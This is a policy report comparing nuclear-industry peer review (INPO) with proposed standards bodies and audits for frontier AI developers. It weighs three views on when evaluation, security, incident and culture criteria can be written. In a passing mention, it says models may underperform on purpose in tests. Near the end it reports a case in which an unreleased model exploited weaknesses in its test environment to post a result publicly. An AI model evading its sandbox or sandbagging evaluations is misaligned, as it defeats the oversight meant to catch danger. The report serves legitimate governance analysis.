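# Is frontier AI safety practice mature enough for peer-review performance criteria?

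## What INPO reviewers check, and what an AI version would have to specify

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the American nuclear power industry's peer-review body. The industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member ever since. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to its members' plants to watch the work, compare it with written performance objectives and criteria, and score the plant. "Peer review" here means review by people who do the same job elsewhere, not the refereeing of scientific papers.

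AI companies are now setting up a common standards body and outside auditors, an arrangement similar to INPO's. Reviewers would go into a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) and judge how it tests its models, protects them and responds when things go wrong. But reviewers need written criteria, and nobody can write good ones until the companies' practice has settled enough to be worth writing down. Criteria written before then may lock in immature practices, since companies tend to do what reviewers check. Judging whether frontier AI practice has settled enough requires looking at the details, starting with what INPO's reviewers do at a plant.

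### How a plant evaluation runs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants for compliance with federal rules, while INPO measures them against what it calls standards of excellence, which often go further. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The chapter is INPO's account of itself, so its praise for the results should be treated with some caution, but it describes the procedures in detail. INPO has about 305 permanent staff and a budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. Member companies also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, bringing the total to about 375, and INPO expected about 650 more people to join it for short assignments in 2025.

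INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller follow-up. The full review follows the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the international counterpart whose Atlanta centre INPO runs. Its teams have historically had 18 to 25 members. According to WANO's *peer review* page, WANO has moved since the Fukushima accident of 2011 towards a full review every four years, with a follow-up at the two-year point. In the United States, the follow-up is called a "continuum site visit". Its core team has four people: the INPO employee who tracks the plant all year, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting and one peer from the industry. INPO adds reviewers if the plant's record warrants it.

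Twelve WANO experts spent two weeks at Russia's Novovoronezh plant, from 13 to 27 August, reviewing 12 areas of work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. WANO's Moscow centre ran the review, so it is only a rough guide to an American visit.

Preparation for a review starts long before the main visit. Plants send operating data to a shared INPO database every month, and each of INPO's monitoring leaders follows about six stations, looking for early signs of decline. Reviewers also observe the station before the main visit, during refuelling outages or other busy periods, presumably because people cut corners when they are short of time.

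On site, the reviewers watch people work. They observe operating crews handling abnormal and emergency conditions in a simulator and, when the timing allows, start-ups, shutdowns, and fire and emergency drills. The written objectives and criteria cover 15 areas. Some are technical departments, such as maintenance or chemistry, and others, such as leadership, apply to the whole station. INPO expects the team to consider safety culture throughout the review, starting with its first look at the data, and the timetable sets aside no separate time for it.

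The team then writes up the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement", called "areas of concern" on smaller visits, and INPO gives the station an overall score from 1 to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting, where the team often adds subjective comments. INPO describes these comments as "often intuitive" and intends them to catch problems before they show up in the numbers.

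INPO expects members to deal with every area for improvement, and it checks that they have. It sorts stations into three levels of attention, and the weakest need a recovery plan with outside help. If a company won't respond, INPO's chief executive calls the company's chief executive. INPO then approaches the company's board and may eventually suspend the company. Evaluation results also affect insurance rates, and the industry's mutual insurer receives copies of the reports.

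Three Mile Island provides an early example of follow-up. In September 1984, the vice president in charge of the undamaged reactor there updated INPO by letter on the plant's response to a May 1983 evaluation, having already produced a status report that March. The letter is public because it went into the regulator's files along with a *Notice to the Commission, Appeal Board, Licensing Board and Parties* (1984). Such correspondence normally stays private, as do the evaluation reports. INPO justifies this secrecy by arguing that plant staff will speak frankly only if they trust reviewers to keep what they hear private and use it constructively.

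### Objectives, criteria and rules

A performance objective is the result an organisation should achieve in one area of its work. A criterion is an observable condition that reviewers use to judge whether the organisation has met the objective. A prescriptive rule specifies the action the organisation must take.

The NRC explains two styles of regulation using the example of backup diesel generators, which supply a reactor's safety equipment when outside power fails. In the prescriptive style, the regulator tells the plant which maintenance, tests and inspections to carry out and exactly how often. In the performance-based style, the regulator sets a target, such as 95 percent reliability, and leaves the plant considerable freedom in how to meet it.

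WANO's objective for equipment is looser than both. It reads, in part, "High levels of reliability are achieved for equipment that supports nuclear safety", and gives no number. A reviewer would have little to check with that sentence alone, so criteria supply the detail. A hypothetical criterion might require staff to trace every failed start of a diesel to a cause and correct that cause before the next scheduled test. A reviewer could check that from the logs in an afternoon, and the plant could still choose its own method of finding causes.

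The invented example is a process criterion because it concerns how people do the work, while the 95 percent target would be an outcome criterion because it concerns a measured result. For an AI developer, a process criterion might be that someone independent checks the results of safety tests. An outcome criterion might be a maximum score for a model on a test of some dangerous capability. Much of the later argument depends on which kind of criterion is meant.

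INPO generally holds its members to the text less strictly than the word "criteria" suggests. In its *Guidelines for Performance Improvement at Nuclear Power Stations* (2005), available on the regulator's website, INPO expects member companies to carry out the intent of the guidelines but accepts that they may do so in different ways. The guidelines rank a step below the criteria and supply detail for them. On the criteria themselves, WANO tells plants that they need not meet every one to achieve excellence in an area. Reviewers therefore have to weigh one thing against another, and a finding is a judgement about the whole area rather than a count of criteria met.

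Some passages in the 2005 guidelines are easier to check than others. One describes people from outside the station periodically joining its self-assessment teams. A reviewer can verify that from a list of names, though "periodically" is open to interpretation. Another describes managers in high-performing organisations as people who believe the least positive feedback they get, which is a good trait but very hard to observe in two weeks. INPO issued the document as a preliminary version and planned to revise it after about a year of use, so the industry was still adjusting its wording after decades of operating reactors.

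INPO sets hard requirements in one part of its system, which covers reporting and responding to events. After a significant event, or when a bad trend appears across several plants, it can issue an event report with recommendations. Stations must comply with the top two of the four levels of report, and evaluation teams check on site whether a station's response worked. Members must also report the most urgent events to INPO within six business days and submit a complete record of routine ones within 90 days. So INPO is most exact mainly where the industry already has an accident or a run of failures to learn from.

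The objectives and some of the guidelines are public, but only members can see the criteria that reviewers apply. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists some 50 objectives without their criteria. INPO and WANO have jointly published an updated set of objectives and criteria, so the WANO list is a fair guide to what INPO's reviewers work from.

Anyone drafting an AI version from outside the nuclear industry can therefore borrow the objectives but will have to write the criteria from scratch, which is harder. WANO's entry on emergencies begins, "Personnel, plans, procedures, facilities and equipment are maintained ready to respond to emergencies". An AI company could adopt that wording unchanged with little internal objection, but hardly anyone there could say what would count as failing to meet it.

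### What an AI version would cover

An AI version would need criteria in at least four areas. Evaluation criteria would have to specify who runs the structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability (elicitation), and what the company does about the results. Security criteria would have to specify how well a developer must protect its models and surrounding systems from theft and tampering, and against what sort of attacker. Incident response criteria would have to define an incident and set out how fast the company must contain it, whom it must tell, and how it shows that it learned from it. Safety culture criteria would have to name signs a visitor could see that staff and leaders put safety first when it conflicts with other pressures.

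WANO's public list includes objectives for safety culture, emergency response and learning from past events, which gives a drafter something to adapt for two of the four areas. It has no objective for security against theft or attack, or for finding out what a plant can do. A reactor's designers already know what it can do, but the developer of a new AI model has to find out by testing, so the INPO comparison helps least with evaluation.

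### Why the question is live

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A little over a week later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

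Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, rather than on INPO, but it would need much the same kind of written standards as INPO. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says these would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

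A fuller account in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds a fourth task, which is to spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. The working group's members had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that already does some testing. They expected SAFA to write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and details may well have changed since.

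Separately, on 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

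The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the White House set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

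The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what standards the audit will apply. Each company also has its own internal standards. Unless the companies coordinate, there could be six different sets by February, and a clean audit of one company would be little help in comparing it with another.

Congress may overtake both efforts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to run an evaluations regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The drafting problem would remain, because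 a federal examiner deciding whether to license a model needs a defensible text at least as much as a visiting peer does.

### Four tests of maturity

People who disagree about AI criteria often mean different things by "mature." Here, a practice is mature if it passes four tests. These tests are the report's own and don't come from INPO or the companies behind SAFA.

One test is whether practitioners at rival companies, asked separately, would describe roughly the same thing as good practice. INPO writes its standards with its members, so disagreements can come out before publication. Agreement alone is weak evidence, though, because a whole industry can share a bad habit.

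A criterion should also be valid, meaning that meeting it lowers risk. Validity is the hardest of the four properties to establish. INPO has a good record to point to: the median American plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its full output, unplanned shutdowns are far less frequent than they were, and fewer stations fall into the lower scoring categories. But INPO awards those scores itself, and the federal regulator was working on the same plants in the same years, so no one can tell from these figures how much any single criterion contributed. It would be unfair to demand more proof for AI criteria than exists for nuclear ones, but a drafter should at least be able to explain how meeting a criterion makes a company safer.

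Reviews should also be reliable, meaning that different reviewers looking at the same company should reach the same finding. A simulator exercise helps because two teams can watch crews handle the same emergency. The intuitive remarks that INPO's teams make to chief executives would probably vary too much between reviewers to meet this standard. Those remarks may still be very useful to the executives, but it would be rash to base a score on them.

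Finally, a criterion must stay useful long enough to be worth writing. INPO visits each plant about every two years, so if a criterion became outdated after twelve months, no team would check the same plant against it twice. Reviewers could visit AI companies more often, but drafting a criterion and getting competitors to accept it would take just as long.

A criterion that does well on some of these tests tends to do badly on others. People readily agree on a vague criterion, and it lasts for years, but two reviewers will read it differently. Reviewers applying an exact, numerical criterion should reach the same finding, but by the next visit the criterion may be out of date or measuring the wrong thing. The 95 percent target for diesel generators largely avoids this problem because diesel engines change slowly and failures to start are easy to count.

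## Three views on whether AI criteria can be written now

Hardly anyone thinks frontier AI practice already passes all four tests of maturity, but people disagree about what to do until it does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's frontier AI law into effect, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's lawmakers tried to ease the dilemma in 2025 by letting companies design their own risk management, provided they disclose the evidence behind it and government bodies can check their claims. That should produce better evidence over time, but a reviewer visiting two companies next year would still need one set of written criteria for both.

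Some people would write the criteria now and revise them often. Others think the methods the criteria would rely on have to exist first. A third group would begin with how companies work and treat test results as provisional for some years. Most of these people were writing about laws, audits or pre-release tests, where a failure might keep a product off the market. INPO's criteria leave reviewers more room for judgement, so a weak criterion would probably do less harm in a peer review than in a licensing decision.

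### Write criteria now and revise them often

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made the best-known case for starting soon in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the July 2026 proposal that led to SAFA. He argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, is probably only a few years away. If he is right, a standards body that waited for practice to settle would publish its criteria after the models that most needed them were released.

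Under his plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model scoring above certain thresholds as "frontier-class". The developer would share that model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Once the testing protocol had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

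Hassabis expects the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter to begin with, replacing any that are outdated or that models pass too easily. Companies would help with the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so that developers couldn't tune their models to the questions. He also wants the body to encourage good practice inside companies, such as publishing technical details of each model, keeping strong internal cybersecurity, vetting key staff and funding safety research properly. These practices would be more familiar to an INPO reviewer than the tests, and few of them would need rewriting every quarter.

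Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain how criteria might remain usable despite so much revision. Their January paper has dozens of contributors from research groups, universities and testing organisations, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria fixed in advance, but acknowledge that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. They therefore want companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to start drafting and testing criteria.

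They propose lasting goals that describe in general terms what an audit should achieve, with more specific practices under each goal that change as AI models' capabilities do. They take the idea from American financial auditing, where an oversight board sets out auditors' general duties, and it also resembles INPO's split between objectives and criteria. For example, the goal that a developer knows what a model can do before releasing it could stand for a decade. The practice under it might specify the tools and computing budget that testers give the model, and would need rewriting whenever models learned to use better tools.

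Brundage and colleagues see two risks in writing AI criteria now. The first is Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people tend to work on the measure at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. The second is that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change completely in months. Criteria that are too rigid lead to box-ticking, and criteria that are too loose let companies shop around for a lenient auditor.

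Finance offers a precedent for revising rules quickly. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, describes how the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, changes its rules. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the federal regulator has 60 days to reverse them. A wholesale rewrite goes out for comment first and often takes a few months. Thomas would use the faster process for updates to AI benchmarks and testing protocols.

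Perhaps the most practical argument for writing criteria now is that governments are already judging models without them. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who has since joined OpenAI, made this complaint in June 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The Trump administration had just revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball thought the security concerns were legitimate, but he objected that nobody, including the officials involved, knew what a company had to do to satisfy them, so every request for a broad release would be refused. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, so weeks spent guessing at the requirements are expensive.

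The government's criteria for testing AI models were still unclear in October. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the executive order behind the testing relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability and does not publicly define the models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order also gives "trusted partners" early access to models, but there are no established criteria for choosing them. Even a mediocre published criterion would be better, because companies could read it, prepare for it and dispute it.

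The best reply is that revision only helps if someone can tell whether the criteria are working. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective, but he doesn't say who would decide that, or on what evidence. Fortune's Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Such a roadmap would be hard to write because the disasters that the tests should prevent are rare. A few years without one would be weak evidence that the tests work, and companies passing the tests would be even weaker evidence.

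Frequent revision also makes it harder for reviewers to measure progress. A test updated every quarter would go through about eight editions between INPO-style visits, and nobody could tell whether a company had improved or the test had become easier. Ball himself thought a federal safety standard issued in June might be irrelevant by September. Quick updates can fix an outdated test, but they help less if the test measured the wrong thing from the start, because the people writing the replacement may well make the same mistake.

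### Build the methods first

A criterion usually relies on an existing method. It's reasonable to expect a nuclear plant to trace every failed diesel start to a cause because engineers know how to investigate a diesel generator. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that proposals for governing AI keep relying on methods that nobody has built. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what each provision of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law would need to work.

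In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes that developers evaluate their models for severe risks, publish reports on how they did so, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan's main criticism is that OpenAI presents these duties as a list, although they have to be put in place in order. Auditors need common standards to audit against, and someone has to certify that the auditors are competent. The certifier needs agreed ways of assessing models, and those depend on agreed definitions. Khan expects this work to take several years, but OpenAI covers it in a few sentences.

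The gaps are widest for the dangers that worry people most. No agreed method exists for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan adds that even hacking ability and the ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons lack agreed evaluation methods. OpenAI would have the Center develop the missing methods later, with the companies. Khan worries that whoever writes the benchmark will in effect decide what counts as dangerous. Khan thinks frequent revision makes this worse, because a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology.

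Definitions also take a long time to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Computer security is a much older field than AI safety, so this is a discouraging precedent for defining a "critical safety incident" by the spring.

Khan thinks the greatest danger is putting the quick parts in place before the slow ones. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which could happen with a single vote. If Congress did that before the federal methods existed, the state rules would be gone with no working replacement. Similarly, if a company passed a peer review based on placeholder criteria, its insurer, its board and the government might stop asking their own questions.

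In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer are harsher about the companies' existing practice. They examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are published policies on how each company tests for and responds to severe risks. The versions they read date from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay in a series of personal views, so the argument is not necessarily the institute's.

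Much of their case is that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a difficult hacking task can do at least that much, but one that fails may have been asked in the wrong way or given too few tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose. Several of the frameworks nevertheless treat test results as an upper bound, so that a low score means the company can relax. They also took sentences from the frameworks and inserted the qualifications they thought were missing. For example, they changed Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose" a risk to models that "we assess to pose" a risk. These edits are pedantic, but they show how often the frameworks present a company's opinion of a model as fact.

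Their other complaint is about dangers that nobody has thought of. They compare developing AI to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones you can't detect yet. The frameworks deal best with known dangers and contain almost nothing on those that can't yet be detected. Anthropic, for example, said in its policy that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. The same policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that understanding a danger poorly is no evidence that it is small.

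None of the five frameworks had a process for assigning probabilities to these risks. The authors point out that NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds at which it would stop. Turning the AI frameworks into industry criteria would make their omissions standard across the industry. A reviewer could then find that a company had met every criterion, even though the criteria left out whatever eventually went wrong.

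The obvious objection to waiting is that companies will keep releasing models while the methods mature. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that people learn what good safety practice looks like mostly from experience, and that nobody could have invented the whole field of cybersecurity when software was new. Brundage and colleagues add that other industries often waited for a disaster before acting. The United States began requiring approval before a new medicine could be sold only after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Waiting doesn't necessarily produce better methods, and researchers can at least learn what to work on from a draft criterion that reviewers can't apply.

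Some methods already exist. Khan calls public reporting the part of OpenAI's plan that is most ready to build, because companies already publish frameworks and reports that could serve as templates. Whistleblower protection is also relatively easy, since the wording can come from older laws on corporate fraud and financial regulation. Someone would still have to define which safety concerns qualify.

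Collman and colleagues supply some draft criteria, perhaps unintentionally. They want each developer to estimate the total risk it is creating and the reliability of its safeguards, report how often its tests might miss a danger or raise a false alarm, state how much remaining risk it would accept, and explain where the numbers came from. A reviewer could check for those documents now and question the staff who wrote them, but judging the numbers would be far harder. One company might put its risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent on much the same evidence, and no visiting team could tell which was closer to the true risk. Collman and colleagues accept that early estimates may be guesses and still want them, so it would be inconsistent for them to reject every criterion that the science cannot yet fully support.

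### Review processes first

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept much of this criticism but don't think it justifies waiting. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) responded to Hassabis's proposal within weeks. They find no settled science of frontier assessment. Models outgrow the benchmarks, testers don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate is a poor guide to a system that may change the next day. No institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

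They treat these gaps as design requirements for the new body. It should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a particular day. It should state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is provisional. Its charter should require it to keep revising its measurement methods as the science improves, so that it can drop the caveats when the evidence allows.

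The three authors don't draft any criteria, but one that would suit them might require a developer to decide before each test what result would be worrying, record every result, including unfavorable ones, and test again whenever it gives the model new tools. A reviewer could check all of that from records and a few interviews. Such a criterion would be better than a maximum score on a biology test because it would still make sense after the test changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar, the scientific practice of pre-registration, in which researchers fix their questions and measures before they see any results.

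Process criteria are easier to check than outcome criteria. Thomas considers a proposal for a body that would set only outcomes and leave licensed auditors to verify them. To know whether the auditors' results were valid, the body would have to develop and run its own tests, repeating much of their work. Process requirements avoid this duplication. INPO's experience fits the argument, since its teams spend most of a visit watching people work and could not realistically run their own reactor to check the results.

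Thomas also offers some evidence from insurance, although he uses it to make a different point. Cyber insurers spent decades failing to reduce their customers' risk but have done better in the past several years. Most of the improvement came from getting customers to adopt long-standing practices, such as installing security updates promptly and asking for a second proof of identity at login. Checking a few basic practices consistently seems to have helped more than sophisticated risk models. However, security specialists already knew those practices worked, and it is less clear which practices in AI development deserve the same confidence.

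Starting with processes also suits the schedule of review visits. Brundage and colleagues would assess governance and safety culture in depth periodically, because these change slowly. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would cover day-to-day changes. A visit every two years could cover governance and safety culture fairly well. Ball reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. He would regulate companies rather than models, partly because developers produce many models and may soon be altering them weekly, daily or continuously. A review of one version might be out of date by the time it was finished.

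A company can follow a process perfectly and learn nothing from it. If an independent checker repeats a bad test, the result will be just as wrong but look more trustworthy. Collman and colleagues' worry about missed dangers fully applies here, because careful records show that the testers were careful, not that they would have found the problem. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues, who generally admire the profession, say it has struggled with a focus on procedure that can miss problems affecting a whole firm. A process criterion isn't worth much unless it requires adequate testing, and a reviewer can't judge what is adequate without some view about methods.

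The easiest process criterion to write would require a company to follow its own safety framework, but companies can change their frameworks. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed a commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Thomas reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had also abandoned a safety guarantee for new releases, openly explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that loosened its framework the month before a visit would pass as easily as one that had tightened it, unless the criteria also set some minimum content or required the company to justify the change.

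People might also forget that the early results were provisional. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap" because the public thinks a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI companies would presumably advertise a good review and play down its caveats. Ball expects that an uncertified developer would find few large corporate customers and struggle to get insurance. If so, even a finding labelled provisional would have serious commercial consequences from the start.

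### Where the views overlap

Few of these writers fit neatly into one camp. Ball complains about the lack of a standard, but he would start by auditing companies against their own frameworks, which is close to reviewing processes first. He expects shared best practice to emerge after a few years, and someone to write the "canonical" standards only after that. He and Bengio both contributed to the auditing paper, which calls for standard criteria soon but, in the same section, warns against locking in immature practices, a concern similar to Khan's.

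The table shows how much the three arguments have in common when applied to some sample criteria. The writers didn't discuss these exact wordings, so the answers are inferences from their arguments.

| Sample criterion | Write now, revise often | Methods first | Processes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its safety framework and reports on how it applied it | Yes | Yes, because templates exist | Yes |
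| Staff can report safety concerns without retaliation | Yes | Yes, once someone defines which concerns count | Yes |
| Someone independent checks the results of safety tests | Yes | Only when there are enough qualified checkers | Yes |
| The developer reports serious incidents within a fixed time | Yes, with a definition to improve later | Not until "serious incident" has a settled meaning | Yes, with a provisional definition |
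| The model scores below a set maximum on a test of biological-weapons knowledge | Yes, until the test goes stale | No | Only as provisional information |

Almost everyone could accept the first two rows, so a body that wanted to begin in January could start with those. The methods-first camp starts to disagree in the middle of the table, mostly because the necessary people and definitions are missing. Money and a committee could reduce both problems. The last row depends instead on whether a test score is good enough evidence of danger to justify a limit, which no committee can settle by agreeing on wording.

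Peer review can avoid part of the disagreement. INPO's teams already share impressions with chief executives that they wouldn't necessarily include in a score. An AI team could likewise discuss a worrying test result with a company's leaders without any criterion that made the result decisive. That would satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, and probably Khan, but it would disappoint Hassabis because he eventually wants a test that a model can fail.

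### Where they part

INPO began work in a hurry after an accident in 1979, and each camp would like to claim it as a precedent. If its first criteria were rough and improved with use, that supports writing AI criteria now. But the nuclear industry had already been running reactors for many years under detailed federal rules. If INPO's founders mainly wrote down what good plants were already doing, we could learn little from their success about an industry that is still working out what good practice is.

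People also disagree about how much AI companies already have in common. In the blueprint that Khan marked up, OpenAI sees a meaningful consensus in the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Khan replies that the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and European code of practice don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Both could be right, because people can agree that every developer should have a safety framework and disagree about nearly everything in it. According to Kahn, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", but neither has had to accept a particular threshold yet. Quarterly revisions would require companies to agree on the details every three months.

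The parts of AI safety practice may be at very different stages, although much of the argument treats them as one. Brundage and colleagues point out that security reviewers can draw on an established trade of penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems. Outside assessors have paid comparatively little attention to safety culture. Khan finds wide agreement that companies should report incidents but very little on what counts as one. A peer-review body could reasonably have firm criteria in one of these areas and none in another, and it would then have to choose between the three views separately for each area.

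The hardest disagreement to settle is over whether writing a practice down slows its improvement. Kahn describes a case from July 2026 that could support either side. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on long tasks and found risks that its existing evaluations hadn't caught. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, and it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed test environment so it could post the result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and concluded that it needed to monitor an agent's behaviour across a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to something harmful. A criterion written in June might well have told companies to check each step. OpenAI would then have had to keep doing that for the reviewers while it built something better, or persuade its competitors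 to change the text. A looser criterion, requiring only that monitoring keep up with what the model can do, would have let OpenAI change course at once, but it would also have let a company that still checked single steps argue that it was keeping up.

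## How settled INPO's criteria were when it began

INPO began official evaluations in May 1980, fourteen months after the accident at Three Mile Island, when it had drafted less than half of the criteria it wanted. That is a precedent for writing AI criteria now. But INPO's reviewers were visiting power stations that had been running for years, and they could often see what was wrong without a criterion.

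### From the accident to the first visits

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, issued at the end of October, concluded that meeting federal rules didn't guarantee safety. It recommended that the industry also "set and police its own standards of excellence" for management, quality assurance and operating practice, backed by independent evaluations.

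The industry had created INPO before the commission made this recommendation. The commission described INPO as "recently created" and suggested that it might run the programme.

The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* sets out the utilities' plans for INPO. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, led the work, with committees drawn from utilities, reactor manufacturers and engineering firms. His outside advisers included a former head of a naval nuclear power school, someone who had worked at a laboratory that designed naval reactors, and NASA's retired director of safety. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. Naval practice therefore probably shaped the criteria through these people, though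 the paper doesn't mention any naval manual as a source.

The planners expected a division of about 40 people to write what they called "benchmarks". It would start with what INPO's own trainers and evaluators learned about current practice, then add the event reports that utilities had to file with the NRC, studies of how people use equipment, and comparisons with other countries. An industry panel would check the drafts. The planners wanted to improve existing practices where they could rather than replace them, so they mostly proposed to find what the best plants did and spread it.

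Wilkinson described the early results to the regulator's safety advisers in a letter of 7 July 1980, which is now in the NRC's public files. INPO had made pilot visits to three utilities, one a month from February to April, and completed official evaluations in May and June. It had identified 80 areas of plant operation that needed criteria and had written preliminary criteria for 39 of them. Wilkinson didn't say whether the first official teams kept to those 39 areas.

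INPO then had 67 employees, 19 of them on loan, and hoped to have 200 by the end of the year. It could field two evaluation teams but needed eight to visit every plant annually. Wilkinson called finding experienced people for those teams his "toughest immediate challenge" and seemed much less worried about the unfinished criteria. INPO had nevertheless evaluated 50 operating stations by December 1981, according to *INPO status and evaluation program*.

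### What an early evaluation found

INPO's *Evaluation of Cooper Nuclear Power Station* (1981) shows how reviewers used the new criteria. A team spent parts of two weeks at the Nebraska plant in August 1981 and considered 45 performance objectives in six areas: training, operations, maintenance, radiation protection and chemistry, technical support, and organisation.

Many of the objectives were as broad as WANO's are now. One was "Ensure that shift operations are conducted in a safe and reliable manner". The team relied on the supporting criteria, its members' experience, and good practices that INPO had seen at other plants.

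Most of the findings were practical. The procedure for shutting down the reactor from outside the control room left out important steps that operators should take before leaving, including shutting down the reactor with the emergency controls. Emergency procedures were kept in binders of the same colour as all the others. Some warning tags were so large that they could hide indicator lights. Operators relied on logs, loose notes and memory to hand over to the next shift. Seven of the 22 engineering jobs were vacant.

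An experienced operator could have spotted any of these problems. The utility replied that it had already known about many of the recommendations, but that INPO's attention "confirms and stimulates" its efforts to improve. It put the emergency procedures in red binders and gave dates for most of the slower repairs. At Cooper, the criteria mainly helped to get known problems fixed, which is much easier than working out what good practice is.

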